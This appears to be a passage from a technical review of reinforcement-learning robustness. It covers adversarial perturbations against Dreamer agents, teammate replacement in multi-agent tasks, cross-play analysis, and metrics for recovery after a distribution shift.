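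Misleading the critic of a frozen Dreamer agent does a lot of harm, even though the critic doesn't choose the agent's actions. The critic and the policy take the same internal state as input, so an image that makes the critic predict failure probably distorts that state in ways that also mislead the policy.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the timing of the attacks on four Control Suite tasks, with ε up to 0.12. These are R2-Dreamer's scores under random noise and under the attack on the value estimate:

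| Frames affected | Random noise | Attack on the value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| First half of the episode | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Every second frame | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The agent kept most of its performance when three clean frames followed each attacked one. The random Atari attacks also left some images clean, so they were a milder test than the constant attacks at the same ε.

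An attack on the first half of the episode did more damage than one on the second half. Zhang and colleagues suggest that early errors remain in the agent's memory after the attack stops. Alternatively, the attack may leave the robot in a bad position, which would also reduce later rewards. Restoring the memory but not the robot's position at the halfway point would help separate these explanations.

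Attackers don't always need access to the network they attack. On a task in which a simulated arm reaches for a target, Zhang and colleagues calculated perturbations on one agent and applied them to the other three. The other agents had average scores of only about 0.23 to 0.24 with perturbations from Dreamer-InfoNCE, compared with about 0.44 to 0.45 with those from the original Dreamer.

Simple defences can also look better than they are. Compressing the image as a JPEG, or replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours, restored part of the lost performance when the attacker ignored the defence, but less when the attacker took it into account. Of the eight tasks tested, the defences helped most with sliding a plate and least with balancing a pole, possibly because they blur the thin pole that the agent needs to see.

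## What changes when several agents act together?

The Atari agents played alone, so a shift could come only from the game or from the image they received. When several agents share a task, replacing one also creates a shift for the others, because their actions have different consequences even though the simulator's rules stay the same.

Two delivery robots that meet in a narrow corridor can pass if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left. Robots that train together will settle on one of these conventions, and the task favours neither. If a robot from a "left" pair replaces one from a "right" pair, it and its new partner collide every time, although both are fully competent.

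From robot 1's point of view, the probability of the next state is

p₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ_{a₂} π₂(a₂ | s) p(s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

where π₂(a₂ | s) is the probability that robot 2 takes action a₂, and p on the right is the simulator's own rule. Replacing robot 2 changes π₂ and therefore p₁, even though p stays the same. For robot 1, this is a shift in the transition dynamics. LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, point out that something similar happens throughout training when agents learn separately, because each agent's environment changes as its teammates learn.

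### Working with unfamiliar teammates

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of cooperating with competent teammates whose behaviour is unknown in advance. For example, warehouse robots from different manufacturers may have to work together without having trained together. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for research on this problem, describes the usual test. An agent trains with one set of teammates, and its score is the team's average return when it works with others it has never encountered.

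Agents trained together can perform much worse with unfamiliar partners. In *NestRL* (2026), the success rate fell by 81 percentage points for agents trained with independent PPO, where each agent learns its own policy. It fell by between 5 and 28 points for agents trained with several nested methods, which are designed to prepare them for partners that adapt.

In a *NestRL* task where agents gather food together, the paper's own method succeeded in 86% of 500 episodes with unfamiliar adaptive partners (95% confidence interval 83% to 89%). The episodes involved only ten partners, so this interval may be too narrow for predicting success with a new partner.

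LeRoy and Kolb found no such loss with independent PPO in a game where drones chase moving targets and observers help spot them. The average reward was 125 with the original teammates and 129 when an agent trained with a different algorithm replaced one teammate in each episode. These averages are imprecise because the standard deviations were 142 and 154. Even with 100 episodes per condition, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 41 points either way.

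LeRoy and Kolb suggest that learning alongside teammates that keep changing stops an agent from relying too heavily on any one of them. The drop in *NestRL* shows that independent PPO doesn't always have this effect. The size of such a drop probably depends on how many equally good but incompatible conventions a task allows.

### Replacing agents in a power grid

Fujimoto and colleagues tested the effect of new teammates in PowerGridworld, a simulator of power systems. Five agents, each with its own PPO policy, controlled buildings connected to the same point in the grid. Each agent had its own reward, but all five received a penalty if the voltage at the shared connection left the permitted range.

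The researchers also trained a second group of five agents, which scored similarly. Halfway through each causal run, they replaced one, two or three members of the first group with agents from the second. In a separate test, they replaced one member with an untrained agent.

Replacing one or two agents with trained outsiders had little effect, but performance dropped sharply when three were replaced. A single untrained agent reduced performance even more than three trained outsiders did. As with the Atari results, the plots don't show exactly how much performance fell.

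One bad agent can do so much damage partly because a voltage violation lowers every agent's reward through a shared penalty. An untrained agent may also act more randomly. The standard deviation of the agents' actions was 1.0 at the start of training and could fall to 0.1 by the end.

### Does it matter whether most agents are new?

Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that the group is robust when a minority of its agents change, but much less so when a majority do. Their own experiment gives reason to doubt that this holds in general.

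After three replacements, the team has two original agents and three from the second group. If each of those three controls the same building as it did in its own group, the team is also the second group with two of its five members replaced. The intact second group scored about as well as the first, so in that case replacing a minority of its members was very harmful.

The voltage limit offers another explanation, in which the number of outsiders matters rather than their share of the group. Suppose the voltage normally stays 2.5 units inside the limit, and each outsider uses up one unit of this margin. Two outsiders cause no violation, but three push the voltage over the limit and trigger the penalty for everyone. Three outsiders would also cause a violation in a group of eleven agents with the same margin, although they would be a small minority.

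The result could also depend on which agents the researchers replaced, but they don't say which ones. There are five ways to choose one agent out of five, ten ways to choose two, and ten ways to choose three. If the third replacement was in a building with unusually high power use, that building could account for the sudden drop.

The experiment covers only one pair of trained groups, and another pair might behave differently. Ten trained groups would give 45 pairs, and each pair could fill the five buildings in 30 mixed ways. This gives 1,350 mixed teams without further training, and testing even a random sample of them would be much more informative.

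### Telling poor skill from poor coordination

A cross-play table compares many combinations of separately trained agents. Each row and each column represents a group of agents, and each entry is the average return when an agent from the row's group works with an agent from the column's group. The diagonal contains the self-play scores, where both agents come from the same group.

The following table is a made-up example with four groups of two agents. Each entry averages over both ways of assigning the two roles.

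| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20 | 19 | 5 | 11 |
| Group B | 19 | 20 | 6 | 11 |
| Group C | 5 | 6 | 20 | 10 |
| Group D | 11 | 11 | 10 | 12 |

Group C's agents work very well with each other but badly with those from A and B, so they have probably learned a different convention. Group D's agents score low with every partner, including each other, which suggests they lack skill.

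The average self-play score is 18 and the average cross-play score is 10.3. Researchers often report the difference, here 7.7, as a measure of how much agents depend on familiar partners. But this single number doesn't show which groups are incompatible or which are weak.

*JaxAHT* handles this by dividing the team's return by the best return that any known partner achieves with the same teammate:

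normalised return = return with this teammate / best known return with this teammate

Agent A gets 11/12 = 92% of the best known return with D but only 5/20 = 25% with C. It cooperates with D almost as well as any known partner, while its low score with C reflects poor coordination. The ratio is too high if nobody has found the best partner yet. *JaxAHT* reports that training one new partner for each teammate often underestimates the best possible return, so for most teammates it uses the highest return that any of its trained partners achieved.

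Some measures of compatibility do not account for skill. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) divides the cross-play scores of two groups by their self-play scores. If all the scores are zero, the paper sets the compatibility to 1, because both groups have failed in the same way. A high value is therefore reassuring only if the self-play scores are also good.

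By the same reasoning, the harm from three trained outsiders in PowerGridworld looks like a coordination problem, since both groups did well on their own. The harm from the untrained agent is more likely to reflect its lack of skill. *Turnover-Orthogonal Credit Assignment for Open-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a benchmark designed to study replacement by a less skilled agent. Four agents have to cover a set of landmarks, and a weak agent sometimes takes over from a strong one. Even if the newcomer inherits its predecessor's position, the replacement does harm because the newcomer covers a smaller area.

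Researchers usually test whether independently built agents can cooperate by training one program with different seeds. This shortcut might make the test too easy, because real developers would write different programs. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) examines the shortcut using a large cross-play table.

Wolski and colleagues trained agents for the cooperative card game Yokai with Other-Play, a method that discourages arbitrary conventions. They trained 22 versions of the program, which differed in details such as network design and learning rate schedule, with eight seeds each. They discarded 11 versions with low self-play scores so that unskilled agents would not be mistaken for agents with incompatible conventions.

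For the remaining versions, the average cross-play score was 4.89 (95% interval 4.61 to 5.17) between seeds of the same version and 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94) between different versions. In this case, training one version with several seeds was a good substitute for writing several versions. Wolski and colleagues tested only one game, one learning algorithm and one method for avoiding conventions.

The table also showed that three of the eight seeds in one version had produced noticeably weaker agents. At least one of these three appears in 18 of the 28 possible pairs of seeds in that version, so a few failed training runs can make a whole method seem bad at coordination. The entries in such a table also aren't independent, because each agent appears in many of them. Wolski and colleagues therefore used each seed in only one pairing for each combination of versions, so that their confidence intervals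 would be valid.

Cross-play does not always lower performance. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tested every pairing of five independently trained driving agents and found that they did about as well with each other as with copies of themselves. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), language models played Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other hints. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini among o4-mini players scored in between, as one would expect if the models differed in skill but not in conventions, although the paper calls the evidence preliminary.

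Agents that trained together can also fail to coordinate. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) defines a coordination failure as one caused by incompatible actions rather than by an agent's inability to act well alone. The paper's method searches for situations where such failures are likely. It applies to agents that share a reward and learn separate estimates of how much reward the team can still earn. If one agent estimates 100 points from a starting position and another estimates 20, at least one of them is wrong, and they may be planning for different outcomes.

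The method selects starting positions with large disagreements and runs only those. It exposed more low-scoring episodes than random or evolutionary search alone in most of the configurations tested across four environments. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that a low score doesn't prove poor coordination, since a single agent may have acted badly. The method also misses disagreements that arise only later in an episode.

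### When a shift to one agent affects the others

In causal inference, interference means treating one unit affects the outcomes of others. Interference is common in teams of agents. For example, a faulty sensor in one building can make its agent use too much power, which may lead to a voltage penalty for all five buildings.

Let Yᵢ(1) be agent i's return when agent 1 has the fault, and Yᵢ(0) its return when no agent does. Three effects are worth separating:

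- Effect on the shifted agent: Y₁(1) − Y₁(0)
- Spillover: the sum of Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0) over all the other agents
- Team effect: the sum of the two

Suppose the five agents normally have a return of 20 each.

| | Without the fault | With the fault | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 20 | 17 | −3 |
| Agents 2 to 5, each | 20 | 18 | −2 |
| Agents 2 to 5, together | 80 | 72 | −8 |
| Whole team | 100 | 89 | −11 |

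The effect on agent 1 is −3, the spillover is −8 and the team effect is −11, so measuring only the building with the fault would miss most of the damage.

Agents 2 to 5 would also be a misleading control group for agent 1, even though their sensors work. Difference-in-differences would subtract their loss from agent 1's and give −3 − (−2) = −1, which is neither the effect on agent 1 nor the team effect. The control has to be a run of the whole team without the fault.

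Spillover can also be positive. If one robot slows down and the others take over some of its work, the team may lose less than the slow robot does. An experimenter can measure the effect of the teammates' reactions by rerunning the shifted condition while forcing the teammates to repeat their actions from the control run. If the team loses 11 points when the teammates react freely and 15 when they repeat their control-run actions, their reactions saved 4 points.

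This kind of breakdown needs a separate score for each agent. Many cooperative tasks give all agents the same reward, so the return alone doesn't show whose performance fell. Evaluators can instead measure something specific to each agent, such as each building's electricity use, or replay the episode without one agent's contribution.

### Replaying a wildfire

In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) built a simulator for such replays. A fire spreads at random across a 64 by 64 grid, and four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft try to contain it. At each step, every agent chooses one of 20 combinations of a movement and a way of fighting the fire. The agents share a reward equal to the negative of the amount of burning added in that step.

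The simulator can return to any saved moment of a fire, with its random number generator in the same state. To measure agent i's immediate contribution, the simulator runs one step twice, once with the agent's suppression and once without it:

dᵢ = r(x, P, ξ) − r(x, P₋ᵢ, ξ)

Here x is the state of the fire, P contains all agents' suppression actions, P₋ᵢ contains all but agent i's, and ξ is the random draw that determines how the fire spreads. The reward divides burning time by the number of cells, 4,096. For example, if total burning time grows by 12 with the agent's water and by 14 without it, the agent's contribution is 2/4,096, or about 0.0005.

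Moghaddasi compared matched draws, which use the same ξ in both runs, with independent draws at 32 saved moments, with 256 pairs of draws for each. Independent draws made the variance of the measured contributions 934 times larger, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.999 in the formula for paired seeds. Although suppression can't increase burning in this simulator, 46.9% of the measured contributions were negative with independent draws, compared with none with matched draws.

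This gain applies to a single step. Moghaddasi also replayed fires to the end of the episode to measure the long-term effect of each possible action. With 16 replays per action, the noise was about as large as the effects. In one case, even 256 replays weren't enough to rank an agent's actions reliably. This is probably because matching helps less as the replays diverge, as in the long HIV simulations.

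Contributions measured by removing one agent at a time may not add up to the team's total contribution. If two crews wet the same cell, removing either one changes nothing, so each gets a contribution of zero, but removing both could let the fire spread. Similarly, a team may cope with losing any one member because another does the same job, but fail if it loses both.

A model that predicts a team's return well may still measure individual actions' contributions poorly. Moghaddasi tested four trained critics whose predictions explained 91% to 95% of the variance in the team's return, but the contributions they assigned to individual actions were 9 to 42 times too large.

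The benchmark also includes a change in the team's makeup. Under an earlier version of the rules, Moghaddasi trained policies with four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft, then replaced the bulldozers with two more aircraft for testing. The policies trained on measured contributions did slightly better with the new team, with a burn score of 15.2% instead of 17.3% (lower is better). All agents used the same network, which had already learned to control aircraft, so the test did not include unfamiliar teammates with different conventions. The extra aircraft may also have made the task easier.

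### Disturbing one agent or all of them

Other studies keep the same team and add noise to its members' observations or actions. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) divided the HalfCheetah robot between two agents, each controlling three joints. They trained the agents with either independent PPO or MAPPO, which trains agents using a critic that has information about the whole team.

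Noise in both agents' observations, actions or rewards lowered performance with either method. When the noise affected only one agent, MAPPO's performance fell less. There was also less noise overall in that case, so the result doesn't show that the team compensated for the disturbed agent. The noise was present during training too, so the experiment measures how well agents learn under noisy conditions rather than how a frozen policy performs under a new shift.

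Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested trained teams of agents under disturbances that affected either all agents slightly or one agent more strongly. Their 18 tasks included controlling robot hands, drones, traffic lights and the voltage in a power network. They counted 82,620 experiments, one for each combination of task, training settings, seed and test condition.

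Li and colleagues found that teams that performed better under normal conditions also tended to perform better under mild disturbances, but this relationship weakened as the disturbances became more severe. Robustness when all agents were disturbed also poorly predicted robustness when only one was, so they recommend testing both. However, the disturbance strength was 0.1 for all agents and 0.2 for one agent, so the difference could partly be due to strength rather than the number of agents disturbed.

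Developers often have all agents share a single neural network so that it can learn from every agent's experience. In these tests, sharing often made the teams less robust. It tended to reduce performance with and without disturbances, especially in the traffic and voltage tasks, where different parts of the road or power network need different strategies. In a follow-up analysis, sharing helped when the agents were of the same kind.

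Li and colleagues also measured how well teams recover after a disturbance ends. They started new episodes from the states the disturbances had left the teams in, and ran them under normal conditions. Some teams performed reliably during a disturbance but could not recover from an unusual position, while others failed during it but recovered well afterwards. The policies stayed frozen throughout, so any recovery came from actions they had already learned.

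## How is recovery measured if the agent keeps learning?

When a shift affects an agent that is still learning, its performance usually falls, reaches a low point and then rises again. Suppose agents D and E both have a return of 20 before a shift. These are their average returns in the 40 episodes after it:

| Episodes after the shift | 1–10 | 11–20 | 21–30 | 31–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent D | 8 | 12 | 16 | 18 |
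| Agent E | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

If agents D and E would both otherwise have stayed at a return of 20, each loses 260 points in total. Agent D is better if the shift is permanent, and agent E is better if a return below 10 means broken equipment. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs the immediate loss, the lowest point, the recovery time and the final level.

Similar initial losses can be followed by different amounts of recovery. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 20 language models that kept notes from one task to the next while their simulated workplaces changed without warning. Keeping notes normally raised the models' scores. On the first affected task, this advantage shrank by 36.0 points when resources moved or were renamed, and by 36.6 points when different tools became necessary. By the fourth affected task, the advantage was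 still 0.2 and 8.7 points below normal, respectively. The two kinds of change occurred in different sets of environments, so the kind of change may not be the only reason recovery differed.

How often the evaluator tests the agent also matters. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) trained agents on three versions of a balancing task that presented the same physical state in different forms. They added the versions one at a time, and the agents kept practising the earlier ones. With all four algorithms tested, performance on earlier versions dropped sharply after at least one addition, then recovered partly or completely. The researchers saw these drops because they initially tested the agents every 15 steps. Testing only at the end of each stage could have missed them.

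### The shift adaptation score

Wibowo and colleagues combine several measures of recovery in their shift adaptation score (SAS). They scale performance from 0 to 1, then choose how many episodes to examine before the shift (H_pre) and after it (H_post), and a target that counts as recovery (Z_rec).

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z_pre | Average performance before the shift |
| Z_post | Average performance after the shift |
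| Δ_shift | Immediate change in performance when the shift begins |
| Z_min | Lowest performance after the shift |
| T_rec | Recovery time, in episodes |
| Z_end | Performance at the end of the test |
| Δ_rec | Recovery gain, Z_end − Z_min |
| Z_final | A combination of Z_pre and Z_post |

The score is

SAS = √(Z_final × Z_end) / [1 + (T_rec / H_post)(1 − Δ_rec)(1 − Z_end)]

The numerator is high when both Z_final and Z_end are high. The denominator lowers the score for slow recovery, but less if the agent's performance has risen far above its lowest point or finishes at a high level. An agent that performs perfectly throughout scores 1.

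### Three algorithms on a changing grid

Wibowo and colleagues used the score on their 30-by-30 grid, where an agent has to reach a target. They trained agents with DQN, A2C and PPO for 400 episodes and introduced a shift after episode 250. They ran each algorithm five times with each of five kinds of shift, one per component of the interaction, and five times without a shift. DQN learns from a store of past experience, while A2C and PPO learn from recent experience only.

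Performance was the success rate, with H_pre set to 50 episodes, H_post to 150 episodes and the recovery target to 0.90. The table shows average results for two of the shifts, the displaced view (an observation shift) and the moving obstacles (a transition shift).

| Shift | Algorithm | Z_pre | Z_post | Z_min | Z_end | T_rec | SAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | DQN | 0.958 | 0.440 | 0.168 | 0.612 | 127.6 | 0.530 |
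| Observation | A2C | 0.813 | 0.556 | 0.332 | 0.652 | 123.2 | 0.578 |
| Observation | PPO | 0.733 | 0.756 | 0.540 | 0.900 | 86.6 | 0.733 |
| Transition | DQN | 0.958 | 0.804 | 0.660 | 0.912 | 91.0 | 0.837 |
| Transition | A2C | 0.813 | 0.585 | 0.408 | 0.436 | 90.0 | 0.446 |
| Transition | PPO | 0.734 | 0.458 | 0.292 | 0.404 | 83.6 | 0.386 |

DQN had the lowest score of the three algorithms under the observation shift and the highest under the transition shift. However, scores varied widely between runs, and Wibowo and colleagues note that several differences between algorithms are small compared with this variation. For example, if PPO and DQN both had a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of the difference between their average scores would be about 0.16, and PPO's lead of 0.203 under the observation shift would be weak evidence that it performs better than DQN there.

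For DQN under the transition shift, Z_final averaged 0.844 and Δ_rec averaged 0.252. Putting the averages into the formula gives

√(0.844 × 0.912) / [1 + (91/150)(1 − 0.252)(1 − 0.912)] = 0.8773 / 1.0399 = 0.844

The published score is 0.837 because it averages the scores of five runs. The formula isn't linear, so calculating one score from the averaged inputs gives a different result. For example, if Z_final and Z_end are 1 and 0.6 in one run and 0.6 and 1 in another, the numerator is 0.775 in both runs, but calculating it from the averages, 0.8 and 0.8, gives 0.8. The gap is larger for PPO under the observation shift, where the averages give 0.784 and the published score is 0.733.

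PPO's success rate was slightly higher after the observation shift than before it, but this doesn't mean the shift helped. PPO was probably still improving at episode 250 and might have improved more without the shift, so a before-and-after comparison can understate the harm to a learning agent. Wibowo and colleagues include the scores of runs without a shift as a reference, which helps correct for this.

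### How a larger fall can raise the score

Suppose two agents both have an average success rate of 0.5 after the shift, but the first was at 0.9 before it and the second was always at 0.5. Z_final is 0.633 for the first agent and 0.5 for the second, so the agent whose success rate fell gets the higher value.

This carries over to the full score. If both agents stay at exactly 0.5 after the shift, neither reaches the target, so both have a recovery time of 150 episodes and a recovery gain of zero. Their scores are

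√(0.633 × 0.5) / 1.5 = 0.375 and √(0.5 × 0.5) / 1.5 = 0.333

The two agents perform equally well under the shift, and the one with the higher score has shown no sign of adapting.

The same effect appears in the Gridworld results. Under the observation shift, DQN's success rate averaged 0.440 and A2C's averaged 0.556. Their average Z_final values were almost identical, at 0.644 and 0.643, because DQN had done better before the shift.

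Performance after the shift is enough to keep a consistently poor agent from scoring well, since an agent that is always at 0.5 can't score above 0.5. Including earlier performance isn't needed for this purpose. Relative degradation can make agents that were weak before a shift look better than they are, and the SAS has the opposite bias.

A lower minimum success rate can also raise the score. Suppose two agents both have a Z_final of 0.6, finish at 0.6 and never reach the target. If the first agent's lowest success rate was 0.5, its recovery gain is 0.1 and its score is 0.44. If the second agent's was 0.1, its recovery gain is 0.5 and its score is 0.50. A larger drop usually lowers the average too, which at least partly offsets this advantage.

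These problems matter less if the individual measures appear next to the score, as Wibowo and colleagues recommend. The SAS is best understood as a mixture of general competence and recovery, so it shouldn't be the only basis for deciding which agent adapts better.

### Moving averages hide the immediate loss

The success rate in these experiments is a moving average over 50 episodes, so it can change by at most 1/50 = 0.02 per episode. The immediate impact, Δ_shift, therefore cannot exceed 0.02 in either direction, even if the agent fails every episode after the shift.

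The published results fit this limit. Across all 15 combinations of algorithm and shift, the average immediate change lies between −0.020 and 0.004, and every value is a multiple of 0.004, which is 0.02 divided by the five runs. The −0.020 is for DQN when the agent's starting position changed, and it means that in all five runs, the first episode after the shift was a failure that replaced an earlier success. DQN's success rate later fell to 0.292, so the immediate change is almost no guide to the size of the loss.

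The moving average distorts the other measures too. An agent that succeeds in every episode before the shift and fails in every episode after it would still have a Z_post of about 0.16, because the first 49 averages after the shift include earlier successes. An agent that fails ten times and then always succeeds would reach the 0.90 target only in episode 55, when enough of those failures have left the average.

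A better way to measure the immediate loss is to save a copy of the agent at the moment of the shift, switch off the copy's learning, and test it many times with and without the shift, while the original agent can continue to learn. The thesis *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) similarly defines resilience by how well the agent performs after a change without adapting. It separately reports performance after one episode of experience, the time to converge, and the final level of performance.

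### The area between two curves

A simpler measure is the area between the performance curves with and without the shift. Fujimoto and colleagues use the signed version of this area, which they call cumulative impact. If the agent keeps learning, the agent in the comparison run must also keep learning, because its performance may rise during the test even without the shift.

Calculating the area doesn't require a recovery target. However, the area can't distinguish agent D from agent E, and a late gain can cancel an early loss, so it should be reported with a plot and the final performance level.

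In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) combine the area with two durations. The degradation time runs from the start of a disturbance to the lowest reward, and the restorative time runs from there to the highest reward that follows. They tested an agent that used a frozen policy to manage power flows in a simulated electricity grid while an attacker altered the agent's input data.

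Degradation time and restorative time did not reflect how much harm an attack did. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning cut the agent's total reward to less than 30% of normal, with an average degradation time of 424 steps and an average restorative time of 518 steps. An attacker that used estimated gradients left the reward above 90% of normal, with average times of 476 and 467 steps.

Any noisy series of returns has a lowest point and a highest point after it, so an evaluator could easily mistake noise for a slow decline followed by a recovery. In 100 independent returns with no shift, the lowest comes after about 50 episodes on average, and the highest of the remaining returns comes about 25 episodes later.

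### Time to a threshold

The time an agent takes to reach a set level is easy to understand, but it depends on the choice of level. The 0.90 target in the Gridworld experiments is higher than the average pre-shift success rates of A2C (0.813) and PPO (0.733). A typical A2C agent could therefore return to its old level and still not count as recovered. An earlier version of the framework set the target at 90% of each agent's previous performance. This avoids the problem but makes the test easier for weak agents, since one that started at 0.5 would only have to reach 0.45.

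Average recovery times can also be misleading. Under the transition shift, PPO had the shortest average recovery time of the three algorithms but the lowest success rate at the end. This could happen if a few runs coped well and several failed. Under the policy-implementation shift, PPO's average recovery time was exactly 30 episodes, but there may have been no run that took about that long. The average would also fit four runs that needed no recovery and one that never reached the target in 150 episodes.

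*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) reports how many runs reached the threshold alongside the average time they took. Runs that never reach it count as taking the full length of the test. Timing starts at the moment of the change, but the analysis looks for a recovery only after episodes from before the change have left the running average. Reaching the threshold once does not guarantee that the agent will stay there.

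Luo compared DQN with Disco103, a learning rule found by automated search, on the simple game Catch. Halfway through training, Luo swapped the effects of the actions. DQN's replay buffer, its store of past experience, then contained many examples from before the swap. Luo tested DQN with a large buffer, with a smaller one matched to Disco103's, and with a large buffer emptied at the swap.

| Learner | Runs that reached a score of 0.8 | Average time, in interactions |
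|---|---|---|
| Disco103 | 18 of 18 | 46,300 |
| DQN, large buffer | 1 of 18 | 87,000 |
| DQN, smaller buffer | 18 of 18 | 31,200 |
| DQN, emptied buffer | 18 of 18 | 9,600 |

The test ended 87,000 interactions after the change, so the figure for DQN with the large buffer is the length of the test, not a typical recovery time. Disco103 recovered faster than this version of DQN but more slowly than the versions with the smaller buffer and the emptied buffer. Average scores after the change gave the same order. Disco103 scored 0.516 higher than DQN with the large buffer, 0.090 lower than DQN with the smaller buffer, and 0.315 lower than DQN with the emptied buffer.

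The buffer size could also have affected DQN's recovery in the Gridworld experiments. Recovery measures describe a complete learning system with particular settings, and changing a setting can reverse a ranking of algorithms.

### Regret

Regret compares the agent with the best possible policy under the current conditions. After a shift, it is

regret = Σ (V*_t − X_t)

where X_t is the agent's return in episode t and V*_t is the highest expected return any policy could achieve in that episode. The agent's performance before the shift doesn't enter the formula.

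Suppose agent D's return would have risen slightly without the shift, and the best possible return under the shift is 19:

| Episodes after the shift | 1–10 | 11–20 | 21–30 | 31–40 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent D | 8 | 12 | 16 | 18 | |
| Without the shift | 20 | 20 | 21 | 21 | |
| Best possible under the shift | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 | |
| Loss compared with no shift | 12 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 280 |
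| Regret | 11 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 220 |

Agent D loses 280 points because of the shift, of which 220 are regret. The other 60 are the gap between its return without the shift and the best possible return under it, so even perfect adaptation would not have recovered them. The area is therefore a better measure of the harm a shift causes, while regret is a better measure of how well the agent responded.

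Measuring regret requires knowing the best possible return. On a small grid with fixed obstacles, a program can calculate the shortest path to the target. In most realistic tasks nobody knows the optimum, so evaluators have to use a substitute, such as the return of an agent trained for a long time under the shifted conditions. If that agent is far from optimal, the estimated regret is too low.

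## Does robustness to one shift carry over to another?

A policy that copes with noisy sensors might also cope with weak motors, or it might have learned only how to handle noisy sensors. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 provide evidence because they expose the same agents to many kinds of shift. In their results, robustness carries over between some shifts but not others, and it is hard to predict which from the shifts' names.

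### Equal noise in different places

Gu and colleagues built Robust-Gymnasium, a collection of more than 60 simulated tasks in which testers can disturb an agent's observations, actions, rewards or environment. In one test, they trained PPO on HalfCheetah without noise, then added random noise to either the observations or the actions of the trained policies. The average return without noise was 5,751. Wibowo and colleagues list the returns with noise, shown here with relative degradation in brackets:

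| Noise during the test | Standard deviation 0.10 | Standard deviation 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| In the observations | 901 (84%) | 616 (89%) |
| In the actions | 3,790 (34%) | 3,072 (47%) |

PPO seems far more robust to action noise than to observation noise, but a noise level of 0.10 can disturb observations and actions by different amounts. The policy receives 17 measurements of the robot's position and movement and outputs six motor commands. Noise of 0.10 may be negligible for a speed that varies by several units but large for an angle that hardly changes.

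Observation noise also passes through the policy, which can amplify it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, derive an upper limit on how much return a policy loses through noise. The limit contains the sum

λε + σ√d

where ε is the size of the error in the observations and λ measures how strongly the policy's output responds to changes in them. The second term is for action noise with standard deviation σ in each of d commands, and it doesn't depend on λ. On HalfCheetah, noise of 0.10 in each measurement produces a typical total error of 0.10 × √17 = 0.41. With a λ of 3, the first term is about 1.24, while the same noise in the six commands gives 0.10 × √6 = 0.24.

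This limit helps explain why observation noise can do more harm, but it can't predict the actual loss, because the whole sum is multiplied by a factor that can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If small deviations grow by 1% per step, that factor is about 21,000 after 1,000 steps.

Observation noise of a given size can also do more or less harm depending on how it is chosen. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, Gu and colleagues used a language model to choose disturbances between 0.2 and 0.8. PPO's performance fell further than it did with random disturbances from the same range.

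Chen and colleagues scale some of their observation noise to each sensor's normal variation. This makes the noise more comparable across sensors, but it doesn't make sensor noise comparable with motor noise. It is better to compare shifts at the sizes the agent will meet in use. In logs from a real two-armed robot that inserts a battery into a computer mouse, the delay was 83 milliseconds and the command errors were 0.020 radians. Both correspond to the second of the four severity levels in the simulated tests, so results at that level are the most relevant to this robot.

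The most harmful kind of shift also varies between tasks. *OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used PPO to control simulated robot hands that play the piano. Disturbing the actions or the hands' starting positions reduced performance the most, while changes in gravity and friction generally mattered less. This may be because piano playing leaves little room for error in where a finger lands. Chen and colleagues tested a hopping robot and an arm that pushes objects, and found that changes in the physical dynamics reduced performance the most.

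### Rankings that reverse

If robustness were a general trait, the same methods would do best under every shift. Wibowo and colleagues checked this with published results from RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark for agents that act on camera images. The driving results and the moved-camera test with a robot hand, both discussed earlier, come from the same benchmark. Its robot-hand tasks, called Adroit, also include changes in colour and background. These are the success rates of five methods, in per cent, at the harder of two levels:

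| Method | End of training | Changed colours | Moving background and lights | Moved camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86 | 60 | 56 | 16 |
| SRM | 67 | 37 | 34 | 13 |
| SGQN | 89 | 32 | 32 | 51 |
| SVEA | 51 | 23 | 20 | 10 |
| VRL3 | 90 | 0 | 1 | 22 |

PIE-G succeeds almost twice as often as SGQN when the colours change, but less than a third as often when the camera moves. VRL3 has the highest success rate in training and fails completely with new colours, yet it does better than PIE-G with a moved camera.

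The training figures are again approximate readings from published learning curves. The other columns are published test results, and comparing methods within one of them doesn't require the training figures. The reanalysis doesn't test whether the differences between methods are statistically significant.

In the table, robustness to changed colours does carry over to moving backgrounds. The five methods rank in the same order under both shifts, although SRM and SGQN are close together in each. The rank correlation between these two columns is therefore 1. Between changed colours and a moved camera it is −0.1, close to the 0 expected for unrelated orders. Five methods are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern makes sense because an agent can handle new colours and moving backgrounds by ignoring irrelevant parts of the image, whereas a moved camera changes where the relevant parts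 appear.

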